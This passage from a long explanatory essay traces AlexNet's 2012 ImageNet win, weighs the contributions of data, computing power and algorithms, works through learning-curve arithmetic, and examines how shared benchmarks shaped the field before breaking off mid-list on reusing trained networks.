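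The best published result with hand-designed features was then an error rate of 45.7%, and the Toronto group's network would have done worse than that without dropout. By the autumn, the group had reduced its error to 37.5% with a bigger network and more adjustments.

The bit count explains why the team worried about overfitting, but later work showed that it is a rough guide at best. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained convolutional networks on images with random labels, which can be learned only by memorising them. The networks learned them easily, even with measures against overfitting, and even when the images were pure noise. Such networks can memorise their whole training set, yet they do well on new photographs when trained on real labels.

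Researchers don't agree on why networks this large do well on new examples. The usual theory guarantees good results only for models of limited capacity, so it offers no useful guarantee here. Many researchers suppose that training favours the simplest of the settings that fit the data. LeCun and colleagues suggested something similar in 1998, pointing out that the weights start small, so a big network at first behaves like a small one. However, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new examples. The gains the Toronto group measured from dropout don't depend on the explanation, but nobody can work out how many labelled sentences a language needs by dividing bits by parameters.

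### The 2012 result

ImageNet's official results list two entries from the Toronto team, called SuperVision. One used only the contest's photographs and had a top-5 error of 16.4%, and the other used extra ImageNet data and had 15.3%. The next three teams were from the University of Tokyo, with 26.2%, the University of Oxford, with 27.0%, and the research laboratories of Xerox and INRIA, with 27.1%. All three used hand-designed features with a simple classifier. Their features differed, but they finished within a point of each other, so this approach had probably got about as far as it could without a new idea. AlexNet was ten points ahead, and it beat the Tokyo entry on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to a later analysis by ImageNet's organisers.

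The 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Five were AlexNets trained only on the contest photographs. One of these had an error of 18.2% by itself, and averaging the predictions of all five brought it to 16.4%. The other two networks had a sixth convolutional layer. The team first trained them on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, some 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, and then continued their training on the contest's 1,000 categories, a method known as pretraining and fine-tuning. One of these networks had an error of 16.6% by itself.

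A single network's error fell by 1.6 percentage points when it was trained on more than ten times as many photographs, though some of that drop may have come from the extra layer. A single network trained only on the contest photographs would still have won by eight points.

### New, or only bigger

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 grey pixels | 224 × 224 colour pixels |
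| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Passes through the data | 20 | about 90 |
| Response of a unit | S-shaped curve | ReLU |
| Shrinking the maps | average of 2 × 2 blocks | largest value in overlapping 3 × 3 blocks |
| Made-up training examples | distorted digits | random patches, mirroring, colour changes |
| Dropout | no | yes |

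AlexNet and LeNet-5 share the same basic plan. The missing connections between AlexNet's two graphics cards also had a precedent in LeNet-5, where most filters in the second convolutional layer took input from only some of the preceding feature maps. This was partly to save computing and partly to make the filters learn different things.

The output layers differ more. LeCun and colleagues compared the network's last 84 numbers with a 7-by-12-pixel drawing of each character, which they had designed by hand, instead of giving each character a simple on-off unit. They warned that one unit per category tends to work badly with more than a few dozen categories, because S-shaped units are hard to keep off nearly all the time. AlexNet has one unit for each of 1,000 categories and works well. Its softmax formula only compares the scores with each other, so no unit has to hold a fixed "off" value.

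Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, described AlexNet as LeCun's network with "a few twists" and a large training set. That describes the design fairly, but the twists made training at that scale workable. ReLUs made it practical to train such a network repeatedly on a home computer, and without dropout its largest layers made its results worse. Both techniques predate AlexNet, and other convolutional networks trained on graphics chips had already won smaller image contests in 2011.

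AlexNet's exact design was not essential either. Zeiler and Fergus found that its first layer largely missed patterns between fine and coarse, and that moving its filters four pixels at a time distorted what reached the second layer. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time, which lowered the error.

### The reaction

Researchers at the contest's workshop in Florence in October 2012 argued about how much the result meant. As Girshick and colleagues recall, the main question was whether it would carry over to PASCAL VOC, an older contest in which a program has to find and name every object in a picture. A year later at Berkeley, they settled the question by scoring 53.7% on the PASCAL VOC 2010 test with a copy of AlexNet. Hand-designed features applied to the same candidate regions had scored 35.1%. According to Hsu, almost no leading vision papers used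 neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. The old complaint that such networks explained nothing persisted. Even Zeiler and Fergus, who were enthusiasts, found it "deeply unsatisfactory" that nobody knew why the networks worked so well.

Hinton and his two students set up a company, which Google bought within months for $44 million, according to Understanding AI. Google had already trained similar networks to search people's own photographs, which usually have no captions or useful file names. The Google engineer Rosenberg (2013) reports in *Improving Photo Search* that on Google's test set, these networks had double the average precision of the other methods the company had tried. Google released the search to the public a little over six months after the contest. It had trained the network on 5,000 images per category, about five times as many as the ImageNet Challenge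 supplied. These were mostly tidy pictures from the web, such as a close-up of a single flower, but the network also coped with people's cluttered snapshots.

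## Whether data, computing power or algorithms made the difference

AlexNet combined a large labelled dataset, fast graphics chips and new training techniques, so its victory doesn't show how much each contributed. Before and after 2012, researchers ran experiments that changed one of these inputs while keeping the others roughly the same, although some changed two at once. Researchers didn't design these experiments to settle the question, but the results rule out several simple answers.

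### The same photographs with older methods

The contest's photographs were available for two years before the Toronto team won. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and one from the electronics company NEC won with a top-5 error of 28.2%. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, its program used hand-designed measurements such as SIFT, which records the directions of edges around a point, and LBP, which records which neighbours of a pixel are brighter than it. A support vector machine then chose the category.

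Xerox's European research centre, the runner-up in 2010, won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%. It used Fisher vectors, which describe how the small local patterns in a picture differ on average from those in a typical picture, and trained one support vector machine for each category. Fewer teams entered in 2011 than in 2010. Fei-Fei Li, quoted by Understanding AI, considered the 2010 result "only a slight improvement" on work elsewhere, and after the 2011 contest it seemed to her "time to start wondering if we'd lost".

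Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers changed the categories. The 2010 photographs allow a fairer comparison, since researchers kept using them after the contest. In 2011 a method that averaged two classifiers trained on Fisher vectors lowered the error on them from 28.2% to 25.7%. The Toronto network then lowered it to 17.0%. Improving the old approach had cut the error by 2.5 percentage points, and switching to a neural network cut it by another 8.7 with the same labels.

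The Toronto team also trained its network on half the photographs in a 2009 release of ImageNet, which had 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories, and tested it on the rest. The network's top-5 error was 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published method. In both comparisons the network made about a third fewer errors. The team argues in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that hand-engineered methods "do not scale as well" as learning from examples. These two results don't test that claim, because the larger collection also had ten times as many categories and only about 440 training photographs for each.

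A million labelled photographs were not enough by themselves. Every entrant in the ImageNet contest had them, and the best entry with hand-designed features still had an error of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012.

### The same chips with fewer photographs

A Swiss group had convolutional networks and fast chips, but small datasets. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program that trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, including two GTX 580s, the same type of card Krizhevsky later used. The program ran 10 to 60 times faster than an equivalent one on an ordinary processor. For one of the group's largest networks, a pass through the training data took 35 minutes instead of 35 hours.

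The networks closely resembled LeNet-5 and still used its S-shaped activation function. They set records on three small image sets. Their error was 0.35% on the handwritten digits and 19.5% on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny colour photographs on which Krizhevsky had also worked. The previous best on CIFAR-10 was 20.4%.

The group's experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, suggest that extra computing power could do little with so few examples. Shifting the pictures at random by up to 5%, which in effect supplied extra examples, cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3%. Increasing the number of filters in each layer from 100 to 400 then cut it only to 19.5%, although each pass through the data took eight times as long. The last step, from 300 filters to 400, gained nothing.

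Their third image set, NORB, had training photographs of only five different objects per category. The network learned these within a few passes and then got 7.9% of the test pictures wrong. Adding hand-designed contrast filters in front of the network halved the error to 3.9%, but similar filters made results on CIFAR-10 slightly worse. Expert knowledge seems to have made up for a lack of variety in the examples, but to have been useless or harmful once the examples were varied enough.

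The group then entered contests. In the essay *2011* (2021), Schmidhuber, who led the laboratory, lists four wins before AlexNet's: for Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011, and for outlining structures in images and finding signs of cancer in tissue in 2012. In the traffic-sign contest, the network misread 0.56% of the signs, compared with about 1.2% for people. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) adds that it made a third as many errors as the closest rival network, by Sermanet and LeCun, and a sixth as many as the best method without a neural network.

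A year before AlexNet, a convolutional network running on graphics chips had beaten both its rivals and human readers at recognising traffic signs, but most vision researchers kept to their methods. One likely reason, which Schmidhuber's survey acknowledges, is that traffic signs are a "highly restricted" domain. Designers make signs easy to tell apart, while dogs are harder to recognise because their breeds, poses and backgrounds vary more. The Toronto team similarly thought datasets of tens of thousands of images were adequate for simple tasks but not for recognising objects in realistic settings.

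The Swiss group, however, was still making progress with small datasets. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged several networks, each trained on images prepared in a different way, and again improved the best results on many of the usual benchmarks. Progress was therefore possible without more photographs, although it took more photographs to persuade people.

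### Speech recognition changed earlier

Speech researchers took up deep networks before ImageNet could have influenced them. In 2009, Hinton's group trained a network to recognise speech on Nvidia chips. Hinton was surprised by how well it worked, and he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey, lists a Microsoft speech system from 2011 beside AlexNet as an early success of deep learning. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) puts the start of the deep-learning era between 2009 and 2012, partly because by early 2012 leading speech laboratories already expected major advances from deep networks.

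Speech researchers had less data than ImageNet's users, at least by one measure. TIMIT, a standard set of recordings for early experiments, has 462 speakers in its training set, according to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013). But a speech program cuts a recording into overlapping windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and in TIMIT each window has a label for the sound being spoken. One hour of speech therefore supplies 360,000 labelled examples. Neighbouring windows are almost identical, so they provide much less information than 360,000 separate photographs. Even so, speech researchers had more labels than the number of speakers suggests, which may be one reason they changed their minds sooner.

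### Three accounts of the same years

Schmidhuber argues that computing power mattered most, and that the "only really important" task at the time was to speed up known training methods with graphics chips. ReLUs and dropout helped AlexNet, he writes, but nobody needed them to win contests. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) similarly argues that only a massive increase in computation and some stabilising response curve were strictly necessary for the breakthrough.

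Li's account gives equal weight to neural networks, large datasets and graphics chips. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, looking back in 2017, credited the pioneers of convolutional networks but called Li's labelled data "the essential missing ingredient". In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) claim "unanimous agreement" that the revolution came from big labelled datasets and computing power, but they overlook Schmidhuber's disagreement.

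Schmidhuber's group wrote the fast program and Li's group made the dataset, so each benefits if its own contribution gets the credit. The Toronto team's statement is more persuasive because the team calls someone else's work decisive, although the statement also implies that neural networks had been the right idea all along.

Schmidhuber is right about priority, and the Toronto team acknowledged that its design was "somewhat similar" to Cireşan's. His claim about ReLUs and dropout holds for the contests his group won, but it is much weaker for ImageNet, where the Toronto team's early network without dropout did worse than hand-designed features. Training the Swiss network on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 2011 would have been the most informative experiment. His group evidently didn't enter the network in the ImageNet contest, since Schmidhuber reports that it won every contest it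 entered in 2011 and 2012.

### Better algorithms on the same photographs

The contest's training set stayed the same after 2012, but the winning error kept falling. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives winning top-5 errors of 16.4% for 2012, 6.7% for 2014, 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017. Later winners had both more computing power and better algorithms, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

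Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a way to do so. They fixed the result and measured how much calculation each new design needed to reach it. Their target was the score of their own copy of AlexNet, a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. For each later network they multiplied three numbers:

training cost = operations per photograph × photographs per pass × passes needed to reach 79.1%

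By 2019, training a neural network to AlexNet's accuracy took one forty-fourth as many operations (additions or multiplications) as AlexNet had needed in 2012. The number had halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have made the hardware only 11 times more efficient.

The later networks reduced total calculation in different ways. GoogLeNet, from 2014, did more than twice as much calculation per photograph as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the training set. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 network behind the headline figure, did half as much calculation per photograph as AlexNet and needed about four passes instead of 90. Hernandez and Brown call the reduction in passes data efficiency, although the networks still trained on the same 1.2 million photographs.

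The factor of 44 is probably a little too high. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 passes, and if Hernandez and Brown had stopped it there, they would have found a 30-fold gain. They also reduced the training step size smoothly for the newer networks but kept AlexNet's original schedule of sudden drops. The smooth schedule alone often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

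Even a 30-fold gain from better algorithms casts some doubt on the claim that computing power was the one indispensable input. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, or roughly 260 card-hours. A 44-fold gain would cut that to six hours. If an ordinary processor of the period was 10 to 60 times slower than a graphics card, as in Cireşan's experiments, it could have done the same job in about three days to two weeks. This estimate is rough, because new designs don't always run at full speed on old chips. But with the algorithms of 2019, a student in 2012 who was willing to wait might not have needed graphics cards.

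More efficient algorithms had to be discovered, and that took a great deal of computing. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the gain to architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs automatically. Fast chips made experiments easier to run, and the experiments produced methods that needed less calculation. Hernandez and Brown also note that the gains from better algorithms and more hardware multiply. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more computing power in 2018 than in 2012, and the pair estimate that better algorithms made this equivalent to an increase of 7.5 million times.

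### Fewer labels

Hernandez and Brown compared only networks trained on the full training set. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) trained a new network on each of several random samples of ImageNet's labelled photographs, from 1% to 100% of them. The best design for every sample size was ResNet-200, a network with 200 layers in which the signal can bypass most blocks of layers. It has about 60 million parameters, as many as AlexNet. They tuned the network for small samples and made extra examples by extensively altering the training photographs, so the results are close to the best that labels alone could give at the time.

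ResNet-200 had a top-5 error of 16.1% when trained on 10% of the ImageNet labels, or about 128 photographs per category. A single AlexNet trained on all the labels had an error of 18.2%. Seven years of better algorithms and faster computers had therefore made up for losing 90% of the labels.

Later improvements could not make up for a much smaller dataset. When a network from 2019 was trained on 5% of ImageNet's labels, or 64 photographs per category, its five guesses missed the right answer 24.8% of the time, only slightly better than hand-designed features had managed in 2011 and 2012 with the whole set. With 1% of the labels, or 13 photographs per category, the error was 55.9%. Caltech 101 had about 50 photographs in most of its categories, so even the 2019 network would have struggled to show that it was better than the older methods if ImageNet had been collected on that scale.

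Hénaff and colleagues then trained a network on all 1.2 million photographs without their labels. They cut each photograph into overlapping patches, and the network turned each patch into a list of numbers. It used the patches above a certain point to predict the numbers for a patch below, and learned to pick the true patch out from many others. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from other parts. Afterwards they trained the network further on the labelled sample.

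With 1% of the labels, this network, which also learned from unlabelled images, had an error of 21.7%, compared with 55.9% for ResNet-200. It even did better than ResNet-200 trained on five times as many labels. It was also much larger, with over 500 million parameters, but the same design trained only on labelled images did no better than ResNet-200. Most of ResNet-200's disadvantage at 1% therefore came from having too few images to learn from, rather than too few labels.

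The network never saw the labels, but the result still depends on the work done to build ImageNet. ImageNet's workers had already picked out the "unlabelled" photographs as good pictures of a thousand categories, and the network benefited from that sorting.

### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how the error falls as the number of training examples grows. Researchers usually describe it with a power law:

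error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of examples and *b* is the steepness of the curve. The constant *a* sets its height and is lower for better methods. The constant *c* is a floor that more data can't remove, for instance because some of the test labels are wrong.

Two of Hénaff's results are enough to work out *a* and *b* if the floor *c* is zero. Let *n* be the percentage of labels used. The error was 16.1% with 10% of the labels and 4.8% with all of them, so

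16.1 = *a* × 10^(−*b*) and 4.8 = *a* × 100^(−*b*)

Dividing one by the other gives 3.35 = 10^*b*, so *b* = log₁₀ 3.35, or about 0.53. Then *a* = 16.1 × 3.35 = 54. The other five results can serve as a check, since the calculation didn't use them. The last column repeats the calculation with a floor of 1%, which gives *b* = 0.60 and *a* = 60.

| Labels used | Photographs per category | Measured top-5 error | Formula, *c* = 0 | Formula, *c* = 1% |
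|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 55.9% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| 2% | 26 | 40.1% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| 5% | 64 | 24.8% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 10% | 128 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 256 | 10.6% | 11.2% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 641 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 1,281 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Both versions fit well, considering how little went into them. With no floor, the formula reaches AlexNet's 18.2% at about 8% of the labels, or some 100 photographs per category. In the same formula, a better method that lowers *a* to a third of its value has about the same effect as collecting eight times as many examples.

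Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves for several tasks at the Chinese company Baidu, using about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. They split each dataset into subsets of increasing size and looked for the best network for each. Each curve begins with a stretch where the examples are too few for the network to do much better than guess, then follows the power law for a long stretch. They expected the curve to flatten out eventually at the floor, but they didn't have enough data to see this in any of the real tasks.

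The steepness varied greatly between tasks. The last column below follows from the formula. Ignoring the floor, *n* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*b*) to halve the error.

| Task | Steepness *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times as much |
| Photographs, top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| English speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times as much |
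| German to English translation, wrong word pieces | 0.128 | about 225 times as much |

The exponent for top-5 error is close to the 0.53 from Hénaff's figures. Theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, and most measured values are well below both. Changing the network's design altered *a* but not *b*, so a new design that halves the errors on a small dataset should also halve them on a large one. Hestness and colleagues looked for a way to make the curve steeper but didn't find one.

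How much data a network needs before it clearly beats chance depends a good deal on training methods. In the Baidu experiments, networks with fewer than about 25 photographs per category barely did better than chance. Hénaff's network had 13 per category and got 44% right. The Baidu team removed some of the usual protections against overfitting, while Hénaff's team added as many as it could. A researcher with little data can therefore do much better than the standard curve suggests, though only up to a point.

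The power law is not firmly established. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, calls it a good candidate but criticizes most studies for judging the fit by eye, without statistical tests or comparison with other formulas. The hand-worked example has the same weakness, since error floors of 0 and 1% fit the measured range about equally well but predict errors of 1.4% and 2.0% with ten times as many labels.

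Sun and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had the means to test a much larger dataset. They used 300 million photographs with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. A program had derived the labels from web pages and users' feedback, and about 20% were wrong, including mix-ups between tortoises and tortoiseshell glasses. Training a 101-layer network on the photographs took two months on 50 graphics chips, even though the team stopped after four passes through the data instead of the planned ten.

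The network trained first on Google's photographs and then on ImageNet reached 79.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. Top-5 error fell from 6.1% to 5.3%. With more than 230 times as much data, the formula fitted to Hénaff's results would have predicted an error near 1% or lower. The two cases differ, since Google's photographs had other categories and poorer labels, and the training run was unfinished. Wrong labels in ImageNet's own test set also limit how low the error can go.

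The gain was larger in object detection, the task of the PASCAL VOC contest. There, each tenfold increase in the number of photographs added about the same number of points to the team's score. This favoured groups with a very large supply of weak labels, since a group with a tenth as many would probably score lower.

### Why flexible models gain more from extra data

A program with hand-designed features learns only in its last stage, which was the support vector machine in the cat-and-dog program that described fur. A million more photographs would have helped it place the boundary between cats and dogs more accurately, but they could not have added a measurement of ear shape, because the researchers had fixed the measurements in advance. Once the boundary is about right, more examples change very little.

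A neural network can use the extra examples to change the measurements themselves. With few examples, this freedom is a handicap because the network may overfit, and the hand-designed program may do better. With many examples, accidental patterns stop fitting and useful ones remain. Under the law that LeCun's group gave for the gap between training and test error, more data closes the gap for any model. But a simple model still makes the errors it could not avoid in training, so its floor *c* in the learning-curve formula is high.

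The same thing happens between small and large neural networks. Hestness and colleagues trained speech networks of different sizes on up to about 12,000 hours of recordings. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. One with 87 million stayed close to the power law for much longer. For photographs, the best network for ten times as many photographs had about four times as many parameters.

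Sun and colleagues also found that larger networks gained more from the 300 million photographs. In the object-detection test, a 50-layer network improved by 1.87 points and a 152-layer one by 3. They suspect that an earlier experiment with 100 million photographs found little benefit because it used networks of AlexNet's generation, which were too small to benefit from the extra data.

The benefit of a larger dataset depends on computing power, because extra data helps little without a bigger network, and a bigger network takes faster chips to train. This helps explain why people before 2012 underestimated the value of data. The methods they tried stopped improving early as data was added, so they could reasonably conclude that more photographs would add little.

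### The last missing input

Data drove the revival in the sense that it was the last thing neural-network researchers lacked. They had convolutional networks from the 1980s and 1990s, and from 2009 onwards they were learning to train networks on graphics chips. They also needed a large and varied set of labelled photographs, which better programs or more graphics chips could not produce. Li's group spent more than two years making one, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

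The contest's photographs came out in 2010, before the fast program from Cireşan's Swiss group in early 2011 and dropout in 2012. The vision researchers who entered the first two contests had the data but lacked a method flexible enough to learn from it. If the Toronto team had not entered, the best error on ImageNet might have stayed at about 26% for some years. But somebody else would probably have tried a neural network on it before long, given what Cireşan's group and the speech researchers were doing.

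There was also no fixed amount of data that neural networks needed before they could win. AlexNet's design needed nearly all of the 1.2 million photographs to reach its score, while the methods of 2019 could match it with about a tenth of them. But with only a hundredth of the labels, a very good network was wrong more often than right until it was also trained on a million more pictures of the same kind, without labels.

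## ImageNet as a shared test and as a source of reusable networks

Researchers kept using ImageNet long after better methods had made most of its training labels unnecessary. It was the standard test for comparing methods, and networks trained on it were the usual starting point for other vision tasks. A language community with little data can't collect a million labels, but it might be able to create a shared test, a reusable network, or both.

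### How the contest worked

The organisers of the ImageNet Challenge published the training photographs with their labels and the test photographs without them. Each team ran its program on the test photographs and uploaded its guesses to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels. After the deadline the organisers released the scores and invited teams to explain their methods at a workshop. They borrowed much of this format from PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller contest.

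The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had one recorded label but often showed several things. A program could name a desk and a monitor without penalty as long as it also named the recorded object. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried top-1 error and a score that treated confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three scores ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

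The challenge's organisers also checked whether winners had been lucky with the test photographs. At least 20,000 times, they drew a random sample of the photographs, allowing repeats, and rescored every entry on it. In 2014 the middle 99.9% of GoogLeNet's error rates ran from 6.40% to 6.92%, and the runner-up's from 7.05% to 7.60%. With a test that size, even a gap of 0.7 points was very unlikely to be luck.

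The closing slides by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, chart the whole run of the contest, with entries for all its tasks, including object detection.

| Year | Entries | Winner in classification | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 15 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 29 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 81 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
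| 2014 | 123 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 157 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | Momenta and Oxford (SENet) | 2.3% |

Winning methods spread within a year. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the three previous years together, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai won with networks he had designed using the visualisation method he developed with Fergus. He trained them with dropout, a technique from the Toronto paper. The Oxford group, which had competed with hand-designed features in 2012, came second in 2014 with neural networks of up to 19 layers.

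The last winner added a small side network that adjusts the weight of each feature map for each photograph. According to *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), the winning entry averaged the predictions of several such networks over several crops and sizes of each photograph. The strongest single network, given one crop per photograph, had an error of 4.47% on the validation set, about twice the winning figure. Some of the fall in the last column therefore came from averaging more predictions.

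By 2017 the top four teams all had error rates between 2.2% and 3.0%, and the organisers ended the contest and passed its datasets to Kaggle. Their farewell talk, *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), compared the results with a human error rate of 5.1%. That figure came from one trained annotator, who had trouble telling similar breeds apart and sometimes didn't realise that a category existed. GoogLeNet made different mistakes, misclassifying small, thin objects and photographs altered with filters. A network with an error rate below 5.1% was better than the annotator at sorting images into ImageNet's thousand categories, which is a narrower skill than vision in general.

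### Why a common test speeds up a field

Researchers had used shared tests long before ImageNet. American funding for machine translation collapsed in the 1960s after a government review found the field's claims unconvincing. It recovered in the late 1980s, when the defence research agency DARPA began scoring competing teams on the same hidden data. At about the same time a graduate student, David Aha, put several datasets online for anyone to download. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that reusing such datasets as tests transformed machine learning.

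Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the success of shared tests like ImageNet to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on a public task with an agreed score. When all three are easy, a researcher can rerun a new result within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves. Others can then copy any improvement. A field that lacks one of these practices slows down because people have to rebuild each other's work before they can add to it.

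Donoho goes further and argues that deep learning owes its success to these practices more than to its own merits. Competitions had already brought fingerprint, face and voice recognition from poor to human-level results with older methods. He writes that if another technique had won in 2012, the money and talent would have followed it instead. He points to later methods that match AlexNet's score with less computing and clearer mathematics.

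The contest's first two years count against this stronger claim, because entrants had the data, the score and the hidden test and still made little progress. Competition spread a good method quickly once one existed, but it hadn't produced one by itself. Donoho's narrower point about speed fits the record well, although he supports it by comparing whole fields from experience rather than with measurements. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, agrees that these practices made machine learning thrive, and complains that few people study why. He says many of his colleagues would rather develop more statistical tests.

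### Whether the scores meant anything

Statisticians advise using a test set only once, because a researcher who keeps checking against the same answers will end up choosing methods that happen to suit those answers. The ImageNet Challenge kept its test answers hidden and limited each team to two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit allowed about 47. The organisers asked the company not to take part for a year, and the team apologised.

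By a rough calculation, if a program has an error rate of 5% on 100,000 photographs, chance alone typically moves its score by about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good programs would therefore look nearly 0.2 points better than it really was, or less if the programs were very similar. The gap between first and second place in 2017 was only 0.23 points.

Outside the contest, researchers could test their networks as often as they liked. Most papers reported scores on the 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels were public, and thousands of researchers tuned their networks on them for years. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", since by the usual theory they should have failed.

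In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing models on 10,000 new photographs. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, taking Flickr photographs from the same years and giving Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions. The table shows how often the models' first guesses were correct.

| Model | Original photographs | New photographs |
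|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model did much worse. In top-5 terms the best one fell from 96% to 90%, which undid about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line describes the neural networks' results well:

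new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

If researchers had been fitting their networks to the photographs in the test, the newest networks would have lost the most accuracy, because their designers could learn from the most earlier attempts. The slope of 1.11 means that they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the networks scored almost exactly what they had on the original test. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet thus depends heavily on how strictly the photographs were chosen, but the finding that one network beats another still holds with different photographs.

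A copy of the test also reproduces the labelling habits of the original. Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the original pictures, and the gains of recent networks were much smaller when measured with those labels. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, since networks can learn a test's labelling habits without overfitting to individual photographs.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They chose 1,000 unrelated nouns that ImageNet doesn't use, and for each one took 1,000 web images whose captions resembled the noun's dictionary definition, without anyone checking the labels. They then trained six network designs from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt of 2022, with the same amount of tuning for each. The best reached only about 50% accuracy, against about 85% on ImageNet. Yet the six finished in the same order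 as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion as it had there.

Weak labels were therefore good enough to rank these methods, in a test as well as in training. The six designs were milestones with large gaps between them, so the experiment can't show that noisy labels would separate close rivals. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary by Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when a test has a small labelling budget and unreliable annotators, it is best to collect one label per example. ImageNet's makers instead paid for several votes on each picture. That suited a training collection that others would reuse, but for ranking methods it would be more useful to spread the votes over more pictures.

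Rankings have become less dependable since developers began training language models on most of the public web. A model's training data may include the test questions or close variants of them, so a weaker model can outrank a stronger one because more of the test was in its training data. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. He also reports that when a benchmark combines many tasks in one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

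### Everybody on the same few datasets

A shared test attracts researchers, who then have less time for other work. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) counted how often machine-learning papers used each dataset and found that research on a given task was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they counted.

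Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) see two dangers in this. A whole community may overfit to its few tests, and because a benchmark usually gives every item the same weight, rare cases hardly affect the score. The experiments with new photographs make overfitting look less worrying, at least for images, but they don't address the choice of tests. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that every benchmark implies a judgement about what matters, so a method can gain prominence because it suits the tests that people happen to use.

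For low-resource languages this is probably the more serious problem. If every popular test is in English, a method that needs a billion words of text can rank first, and researchers have no popular test for methods that need only a million. Li and Deng list datasets that their makers or the press presented as "the ImageNet of" something, including satellite images, music and medical scans. But a dataset becomes a shared test only when rival teams compete on it, and even ImageNet attracted only four teams in 2011.

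### How to reuse a trained network

Girshick's team at Berkeley, which used a copy of AlexNet to persuade doubters with its results on PASCAL VOC, had few labels to work with. The benchmark's 2012 training set had only 5,700 pictures with 13,600 marked objects, far too few to train AlexNet from scratch.

1. They trained AlexNet on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to name 1,000 categories.
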